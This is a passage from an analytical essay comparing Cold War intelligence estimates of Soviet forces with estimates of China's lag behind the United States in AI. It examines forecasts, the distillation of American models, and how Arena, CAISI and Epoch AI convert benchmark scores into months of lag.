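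Team B had little direct effect on the NIEs, according to Garthoff, and the Senate committee rejected a press report that the team had turned the 1976 NIE "around 180 degrees". But the team's conclusions leaked to the press and supported the growing fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that this window never existed. He cites a projection that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Garthoff counts 10,700 warheads in the entire Soviet strategic force in 1990, including those on bombers and submarines.

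Garthoff traces this alarm partly to the low forecasts of 1963 to 1968. Because the agencies had told officials to expect a small Soviet force, the large one looked like evidence of a more aggressive purpose. The missile gap had probably encouraged those low forecasts, which then helped produce what he calls a second missile gap.

### Forecasts of China's lag in AI

In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a Pentagon advisory board on technology, told a Harvard audience that China was "a couple years behind" in AI, though he predicted that China would win the race (The Harvard Gazette, 2023). He argued that China was behind because it had started late, lacked Chinese-language training data and had lost access to the best American chips. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by CEOInterviews, a transcript site, he put the American lead at "two or three years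 probably", which he called "an eternity" in his field, and he expected the lead to last for a while. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reports that he based the figure on China's chip shortage and the effect of sanctions.

Schmidt later withdrew the estimate, saying in another Bloomberg interview that he had been wrong (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*). Chinese developers had just released models, including Alibaba's Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones, and China had "caught up" or was "very close behind". On 18 November 2024 he returned to Harvard and said that the United States was falling behind (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He now thought that restricting hardware had "worked for a while".

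If China was two years behind in October 2023, as Schmidt originally estimated, its developers should have matched the best American models of that month in October 2025. By his own account they were competing with newer American models by November 2024, so the lag was probably no more than about a year. But his correction, little more than a year after the original estimate, seems to have gone too far in treating the American lead as gone. In 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic still put the gap at six to nine months, and Epoch AI estimated it at about seven.

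His first mistake resembles the one about Soviet uranium. In both cases the United States had restricted something its rival needed, and Americans took the restriction as evidence that the rival was far behind. A shortage slows a country down, but its engineers may find another source or learn to manage with less. The length of the delay depends on how well they do this, which someone estimating it from the shortage alone usually does not know.

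Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, describes an even sharper change. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), he says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged, and that the gap has since fallen to two to three months, or about one generation of models. He does not say how long the change took. If it took a year, Chinese developers must have matched that year's American progress and made up another 21 to 34 months, moving roughly three to four times as fast as the Americans.

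A follower may be able to do this for a while, since it can copy published methods and distil stronger models. But Schmidt was already impressed by other Chinese models in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek's R1 shook the markets. A simpler explanation is that by 2024 the lag was shorter than two or three years. Zhang's current figure may also be too small. It is well below most American estimates, and a Chinese state newspaper has good reason to print it.

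Both men are well known, and their remarks are easy to find because their views changed so much. The remarks show that some informed people underestimated China's progress in 2023 and 2024, but not how common the mistake was. Citing them as typical is selective in the same way as citing only the missile gap.

### What each error costs

Underestimating a rival can be the greater danger even when it is rare, if the consequences are severe enough. Garthoff writes that many Cold War estimators reasoned this way. They thought underrating the Soviet Union could lead to defeat, while overrating it would only lead to spending more on defense than necessary.

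The argument can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is close, *U* the cost of being unprepared if it is, and *H* the cost of needless haste if it is not. Preparing is worthwhile when *pU* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *U*).

If being unprepared would do nine times as much harm as needless haste, a government should prepare whenever the chance that the rival is close exceeds 10 percent.

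The greater harm from being surprised is a good reason to prepare for a threat that is probably not there, but not to report that the threat is likely. Suppose analysts believe the chance is 5 percent but report 20 percent to be on the safe side. The government, which has already allowed for the greater harm from surprise, then prepares when by its own reckoning it should not. Garthoff thinks intelligence officers often added this kind of margin themselves, although deciding how much risk to accept was the policymakers' job.

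In the Cold War, underestimates did less harm than people feared. The Soviet bomb of 1949 shocked Washington but did not lead to an attack, and the CIA had correctly judged that Moscow was unlikely to start a war. The United States kept its lead in warheads despite the low forecasts of the 1960s. The most dangerous underestimate was about Cuba. In 1962 US intelligence agencies agreed unanimously that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles there, but it did. U-2 flights found the missiles before they were all ready, which gave President Kennedy time to respond. The damage was limited because the United States kept looking, even though its analysts expected to find nothing.

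With AI, both surprise and haste may do more harm. Schmidt told his Harvard audience in 2024 that even a lead of a few months could grow, because the first country to build AGI could use it to speed up its science. If so, being surprised by a rival could do lasting harm. He also warned that an AI system with direct access to weapons might start a war on its own. If he is right about that, haste is dangerous as well as expensive, so *H* is no longer small and the formula gives less support for assuming the worst about China.

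The size of the lag matters when deciding how cautious to be. When technology leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, Schmidt opposed it because "it will simply benefit China", according to Fortune (2023). By his estimate that October, six months would have used up about a quarter of the American lead. If the true lead was a year or less, a pause would have used up at least half of it. If the lag is two to three months, as Zhang describes, Chinese developers working at the American pace would catch up by the midpoint of the pause. These figures hold only if Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Developers who learn partly by distilling new American models would slow down too, so a pause would probably shrink the American lead by less than these figures.

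## The view that missile counts are a poor guide to AI

James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, doubts that Cold War estimates offer lessons about AI. Writers who cite the missile gap and those who cite the Soviet bomb of 1949 both assume that they do, though they disagree about which mistake to fear. Lewis considers the phrase "AI arms race" intellectually lazy because AI is a software tool, private companies build it mainly for profit, and many steps lie between a better model and greater national power.

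Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew similar contrasts in 2023, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, which need extensive physical infrastructure and evolved over decades, whereas companies lead the development of AI, and their models may improve a lot during negotiations. These contrasts matter for the precedent only if they change how well anyone can estimate a gap, or what a gap means.

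### Counting launchers and comparing models

In August 1960 American agencies' estimates of Soviet missile numbers differed by a factor of four, but the agencies agreed on what they were counting. Missiles on launchers are physical objects, each much like the next, so photographs could show which estimates were wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI "escapes easy counting" and predicts that rival governments will reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Counting models would be pointless because a developer can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow.

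AI models' abilities are also uneven across tasks. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Although K3 beat Sol on most of the benchmarks Moonshot chose, an independent index ranked it behind both Sol and Fable 5.

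Two honest comparisons of the same AI models can rank them differently if they weight subjects differently. Suppose one model scores 80 in programming and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 70 and 75. If the two subjects count equally, the second model leads by 72.5 to 70. If programming counts for three quarters of the total, the first leads by 75 to about 71. Whenever each model is better at something, the choice of weights can put either one ahead. Lewis makes the same complaint about national AI statistics, which are so numerous that careful selection can support almost any story.

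Missiles were less uniform than this contrast suggests, and people later disputed whether to count launchers or warheads. Lewis concedes that counts never showed whether a country could use its weapons effectively. The count settled the missile gap question because the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, too few for a lead in any unit. The choice of benchmarks matters for AI because the two sides are fairly close. It wouldn't matter much if Chinese models were far behind at nearly everything.

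Chips can at least be counted. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, Baker argues that inspectors might be able to verify AI treaties if they focus on hardware. But chips indicate what a country could train, much as factory space indicated what Soviet industry could build, and factory space was a poor guide to what it did build. Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the best American and Chinese models don't always come from the developers that used the most compute.

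### Months against years

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares nuclear weapons with AI and notes that the weapons take billions of dollars and years to develop. Missile bases were also slow to build, so American analysts in September 1961 were able to forecast nearly two years ahead from the sites under construction.

An estimate of China's lag in AI goes out of date sooner than a missile count, because the lag is only a matter of months. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a spring 2026 essay for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. His figure is at the low end of the published range. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and opposes broad export controls.

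Some of the disagreement may come from when analysts measure the lag. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each one matches the best American model of four months earlier. On the day of a release, China is four months behind. Just before the next release, it is almost ten months behind, because its best model is still the same one. Two analysts writing a week apart could therefore report lags of ten months and four months, although neither country had changed its pace.

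Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt very small estimates of China's lag. Even a developer that knew how to reproduce a new model on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months to train it, while the leader kept improving. A two-month lag would mean that Chinese developers had already been working on the same ideas or only needed to retrain an existing model.

Armed forces adopt new models much more slowly than developers release them. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its more secret work. He cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations in Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If the reports are right, the Pentagon's delay was longer than any current estimate of China's lag. So for most military purposes, the relevant build-up still takes years, and analysts have time to watch it. Hacking is probably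 the main exception, because an attacker can use a new model without certifying it or fitting it into a weapon.

### How a lead can help the follower

When an AI developer sells access to its best model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs. Soviet engineers had no comparable way to use deployed American missiles to build their own.

To distil a model, a developer collects questions that cover the skill it wants its own model to learn, such as programming problems. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It discards wrong or badly written answers, often using another model to grade them. It then trains its own model, the "student", on the remaining questions and answers, adjusting the student's parameters to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answers.

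A model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. If *x* is the question and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training reduces the sum

−log *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − …,

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token after the ones before it. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer itself.

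Distillation originally had a more exact meaning. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns to match all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible answers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders cannot do this with a model they reach over the internet. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, outsiders usually see only the first word.

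AI models can learn more from worked solutions than from final answers alone. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model on school-level mathematics problems. Its score rose from under 1 percent to about 3 percent when it was trained on final answers alone, and to between 52 and 55 percent when it was trained on worked solutions from American commercial models. The model may have started so low partly because it was not answering in the required form, so some of the gain may come from learning that form. The difference was smaller on harder problems, where final answers alone brought the score to 11 percent and worked solutions brought it to between 12 and 16 percent.

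Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to examine how Chinese developers use distillation. The review appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (November 2026). The documents showed that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies had written software to automate it, and specialist workers were preparing the training material. The Chinese government was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though its documents contained no instruction to distil American models.

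Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be reused. Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found military researchers training on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

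These documents are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but not of how much of China's progress it explains. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and algorithms. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

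American security agencies agree with the official. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which cannot be right because OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). That is true, but it does not answer the charge that Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use.

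Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of these, which Lambert considers negligible. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training noticeably. But the best models now also need reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training software rewards its successes. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are no substitute. Beren, who distils models at the AI developer Zyphra, agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data is mostly a starting point and that the larger gains come from reinforcement learning.

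Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation lets a trailing developer get several times as much out of its compute, but probably not ten times. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation tripled their effective compute, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold.

A distilled model may also look better than it is. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that such models appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks but not in full performance. If so, distillation can mislead observers much as the 1955 flypast did, when they mistook ten bombers for twenty. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1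 as a counterexample.

Copying helped the Soviet Union too. It built a copy of the B-29 bomber, and its spies stole atomic secrets. But Soviet engineers still needed factories and years of work to turn a stolen design into weapons, and they could learn no more from the thousandth American bomber than from the first. A Chinese developer, by contrast, can collect better training data from each better model an American company releases. In the market model in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a competitor that distils can train a model at least as good as it could without distilling, whatever the leader releases. American companies could slow this down by keeping their best models to themselves, but they would lose the sales that fund those models.

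### Whether a small lead could be decisive

To deter a nuclear attack, a country needs enough missiles left after one to retaliate. Suppose 100 missiles would do unacceptable damage, and a country has 1,000, of which 200 would survive the worst attack its rival could make. The rival gains little by building more missiles unless they would cut the survivors to below 100. For this reason, in October 1961 Gilpatric spoke of the forces the United States would have left after a surprise attack, as well as which side had more.

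Some writers on AI think that no such level of "enough" exists, because better AI helps to build its successors and a small lead could grow, as Brose and Schmidt argued. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up. At that pace, ten times the normal one, a six-month lead would equal five years of normal progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, describes how AI might locate an enemy's missiles and submarines, making it safer to strike first. If a rival gained such a lead in AI, an arsenal large enough to make missile counts unimportant might no longer be enough.

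Others think any such lead would be brief or hard to use. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from attack by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Sceptics add that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and that spies could steal the leader's advantage. Graylin argues that the AI competition has no end point and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He thinks the first country to reach superintelligence would have to launch an all-out attack almost at once to exploit it, and would suffer devastating retaliation.

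The nuclear monopoly is an awkward example for Graylin. It lasted four years, many times longer than the present AI lag, and although the United States did not use that time to attack the Soviet Union, another government might have. Graylin also assumes that rivals can keep copying the leader. A leader that feared being copied might withhold its best models and use them for its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit of this was noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years and possibly widen the gap.

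So the disagreement depends on whether AI can speed up its own development faster than rivals can copy it, and whether the leader could turn the result into usable weapons before anyone reacted. The missile estimates offer no close parallel to either question, or to the danger that most worries Rendall and colleagues, that the winner could lose control of the system it had built.

### Judging a rival under uncertainty

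The usual reply is that the precedent is about how analysts make mistakes, and they can misjudge a laboratory for the same reasons they misjudged a missile factory. Hatz accepts nearly all the differences between AI and nuclear weapons but finds that writers often use the comparison for purposes that do not require the technologies to be alike, such as warning against past mistakes. Even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can be instructive.

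This defends the precedent by making it more general, but also less informative. The bomber and missile gaps involved the same agencies and the same rival within a few years of each other, so they are hardly two independent cases. They can show how an estimate goes wrong, but not whether today's estimates of Chinese AI are too high or too low.

AI has no natural unit to count, so nobody should expect one discovery to settle the argument as the satellite photographs did. But officials can still learn from Gates, who lost credibility in 1960 when the administration seemed to have changed its measure to get a better answer. They can avoid that suspicion by choosing their AI measures before they see the results.

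Slow correction does more harm in AI because the field changes quickly. US intelligence agencies took about two years to lower their bomber forecast, mostly because they held on to their beliefs about what Moscow wanted. If a mistaken belief about Chinese AI lasted as long, several generations of models would come out before it was corrected.

Analysts cannot judge China's AI by its own chips and laboratories alone, because its developers can also copy American models, just as the CIA could not judge the Soviet bomb by a supposed shortage of uranium. Copying also strengthens Belfield and Ruhl's warning against mistaken sprints, since Chinese developers can distil the models that American companies rush to sell.

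Eisenhower's officials offered the reassurance that the United States already had enough weapons. That reassurance may not apply to AI, and even in the 1950s it did not persuade those who feared a surprise attack. They were wrong about the number of Soviet missiles, but even a false fear of a first strike is dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it can make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

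## How the distance between American and Chinese AI is measured

In spring 2026 two American institutions published findings about Chinese AI that seem to contradict each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. On 1 May CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

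Stanford reported a gap in scores and CAISI reported a lag in time, using different kinds of evidence. The two findings are closer than they sound when expressed in the same unit, though they still differ.

### Arena votes and the 2.7 percent

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from the results of paired contests. If model A has the score *R*_A and model B has *R*_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

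1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

The constants 10 and 400, given on the personal blog realcwl, are the same as in chess ratings. Software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena's founders at first updated the scores after every vote, as chess federations do after games. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), they switched methods because most models, unlike chess players, stay the same over time, so the order of the votes should not matter.

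In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. With a 39-point lead, the odds that a voter prefers Claude are about 1.25 to 1 (10^(39/400)), a probability of about 56 percent. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win for each side, so Claude could reach 56 percent by winning 46 percent of the votes, losing 34 percent and tying the rest.

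Stanford got 2.7 percent by dividing Claude's 39-point lead by the other model's score of 1,464. This percentage means very little, because the scale has no true zero. Arena multiplies its raw results by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". If it added another 1,000, the scores would be 2,503 and 2,464, and the lead would be 1.6 percent, though voters would still prefer Claude 56 percent of the time. If it left out the 1,000 altogether, the lead would be 8.4 percent.

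The level of the scores varies in practice. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which publishes the site's ranking code, includes a sample run on votes released in July 2025, in which the best models score around 1,100. On the public leaderboard in Stanford's charts, the leaders had passed 1,400 by February 2025. Stanford also reports the same 49-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another, probably because it divided once by the higher score and once by the lower.

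The 56 percent is an average over whatever questions visitors happen to ask. If voters preferred the American model 80 percent of the time on the hardest fifth of questions and had no preference on the rest, the average would still be 56 percent. People who use AI mainly for hard problems would then see a large difference between two models that are nearly level on Arena.

Voters may also prefer a wrong answer that reads well. Arena tries to correct for this with "style control". According to its *FAQ*, the Bradley–Terry method can account for additional features of the answers. Stanford used the corrected scores, but style control does not measure whether an answer is true. Stanford HAI also reports a 2025 analysis which found that developers could test several versions of a model on the site before publishing one, and that training on Arena data improved results on tests derived from Arena.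 A developer can therefore raise its score partly by adapting to the site.

Two versions of the same model have also differed by more than 39 points. In 2023 LMSYS found that the March version of GPT-4 scored 49 points higher than the June version that replaced it. Voters may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS thought the site's users might have changed in the meantime, or that the older version might have benefited from never facing newer rivals.

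### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested the models on tasks with checkable answers instead of asking people which models they preferred. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with older ones to compare 35 models on 16 benchmarks. To get one score for each model, it adapted item response theory, a method developed for exams that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time, and treated the models as the students.

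The formula is

*p* = σ(θ − δ).

In it, *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma), defined as σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. It rises towards 100 percent for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

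Differences on this scale are easiest to understand in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Under the formula, a model's odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI then rescales the results so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten, as it explains in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

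OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If DeepSeek has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance, and if DeepSeek has a 5 percent chance, GPT-5.5 has a 43 percent chance.

Arena's scale has the same unit as CAISI's, with 400 points for a tenfold change in odds, so the scales don't explain the large difference between 39 points and 460. Arena measures the odds that a voter will prefer one model to the other, while CAISI measures the odds that a model will solve a task.

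The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
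| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Partly withheld set | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

Leaving aside the mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 got everything right, its odds of solving a task were at most about five times DeepSeek's on any benchmark. Most of the difference between these ratios and the figure of 14 probably arises because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek solves a third of the tasks 2 percent of the time, a third 50 percent and a third 98 percent, for an average of 50 percent. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 22, 93 and nearly 100 percent, for an average of 72 percent. Its overall odds would then be only about two and a half times DeepSeek's, because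 both models would fail most of the very hard tasks and solve nearly all the easy ones.

The single score doesn't show that DeepSeek's weaknesses were concentrated in a few subjects. DeepSeek was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science but far behind in hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench. The gap would have been smaller if CAISI had given mathematics and science more weight.

### Why DeepSeek's own tests implied two months

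In its technical report, DeepSeek used benchmarks it had chosen itself to present V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. Even on CAISI's list, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of nine tests, all in science or mathematics, so a developer that reported only its results in those subjects could truthfully claim to be ahead.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. This safeguard is limited, because an evaluator that wanted China to look weak could still choose subjects in which it expected Chinese models to do badly.

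Two of the nine tests used tasks that developers could not easily have trained on. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may have memorized the answers, and a developer can tune a model to do well on a familiar kind of test. DeepSeek was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software benchmark and 16 behind on PortBench.

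This pattern could mean that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, or that PortBench is harder and leaves more room for a difference to show. DeepSeek also did poorly on the public hacking benchmark, although CAISI estimated that result from a sample of the tasks. PortBench's secrecy and difficulty probably both contribute to the pattern, but nobody outside CAISI can separate their effects while PortBench remains unpublished.

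The test conditions could also favour one side. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own computers, used the settings the company recommended, and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check for errors. It gave all the models the same limits on how much text they could process. Such details can still change a score. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model that CAISI tested later, scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt supplied by its developer.

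### From scores to months

To turn scores into months, CAISI plotted the best American models by release date and drew a trend line through them by least squares, which means choosing the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. If the line is *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the date, *a* the starting level and *b* the rate of progress, and a Chinese model reaches the score *s* on the date *T*, the lag is

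*T* − (*s* − *a*)/*b*.

The analyst finds the date when the line for American models passed the Chinese model's score and counts the months since. CAISI also drew a line for Chinese models and measured a horizontal distance of about eight months between the two lines. The closest American equivalent of DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

If GPT-5.5 was close to the trend line for American models, those models gained 460 points in eight months, or about 58 points a month. A gain of that size raises the odds of solving a task by about 40 percent. CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, which equals only about half a month of progress at that rate.

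The choice of trend matters much more. CAISI gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, a score of 999. GPT-5.5 came out eleven weeks later and scored 261 points higher, a pace of over 100 points a month. At that pace, a 460-point gap would be only about four and a half months. Two models are too few to establish a trend. A line fitted to many models is safer, but a single line hides any recent change in pace.

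Stanford's result can also be converted into time. The top American score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in thirteen months, or about 7.5 a month. At that rate, the Chinese deficit of 39 points is a lag of about five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two dates, but it makes "effectively closed" hard to defend as a description of the same data.

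The remaining difference is between five months and eight, and some of it comes from comparing different models. DeepSeek's best model on Arena in March was an earlier one that scored 1,424, 79 points behind Claude. At the same rate, that would be a lag of more than ten months. By the time CAISI published, DeepSeek had released V4 Pro, but OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

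Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method is a relative of CAISI's, but it works from a model's overall result on each benchmark, not from individual tasks. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and a slope α (alpha), which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A model with capability *C* should then score about

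σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

The slope lets the index give more weight to tests that separate similar models well. Models do not all need to have taken the same tests, so the index can compare a model from 2023, tested on questions that are now too easy, with one from 2026. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so percentages of these scores would be as arbitrary as percentages of Arena scores.

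According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model then available and counts the time since the best American model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Because the lag is averaged over every day, the result does not depend on how recently a Chinese developer released a model.

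The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The difference in scores that month was only about four points. Epoch AI's later figures give 128.8 for GPT-4o, the best American model at the time, and 124.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. In late April 2026 the difference was almost eleven points, with the best American model at 161.7 and the best Chinese model at 151.0, but an American model had first passed 151.0 only about five months earlier.

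The score gap was more than twice as large but the lag was about a third as long, because the best American scores had begun rising faster. Epoch finds that they rose by about 6 points a year until the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterward. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

The index also provides a check on CAISI's result. Epoch scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, slightly below GPT-5, the same American model CAISI matched it with. Epoch relies largely on public benchmarks, so CAISI's private tests were probably not the main reason for its result. But Epoch scores two other Chinese models from that April slightly higher, Kimi K2.6 at 151.0 and GLM-5.1 at 150.9. The margins of error overlap, so any of the three may have been the best. If Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1 was the best, CAISI's estimate of eight months slightly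 overstates the lag for China as a whole.

Kimi K2.6 also shows how much depends on the method of conversion, even with the scores fixed. Models rarely have exactly equal scores, so the analyst has to decide which American model to count from. Scaling01 describes three options, and Epoch's figures give a different answer for each:

| Count from | Date | Kimi K2.6's lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| The first American frontier model above it, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | about 5 months |
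| The last American frontier model below it, GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | about 6½ months |
| The day Epoch's trend line passed its score | around the end of August 2025 | nearly 8 months |

The trend line gives the longest lag because the American models of autumn 2025 were below it. Scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on the timing of one release. But they are slow to reflect a real change.

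All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. If the leader is eight points ahead and has been gaining 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is about seven months. A follower gaining 10 points a year would need almost ten months to reach that level, and one gaining 20 would need about five. Estimating how long an American advantage will last requires the forward-looking lag, which has to be forecast.

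### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. For January to May 2026, Epoch found that the gap averaged eight points and the lag averaged four months. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should be a lag of about seven months, not four.

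Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Epoch estimates the uncertainty in its scores by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample from the real benchmark results, using some more than once and leaving others out, and recalculates the whole index each time. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

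The test is generous, because an open model passes even if it loses to the closed model in 94 of 100 recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate for the open model to be higher than the one for the closed model, the average lag rose from four months to six.

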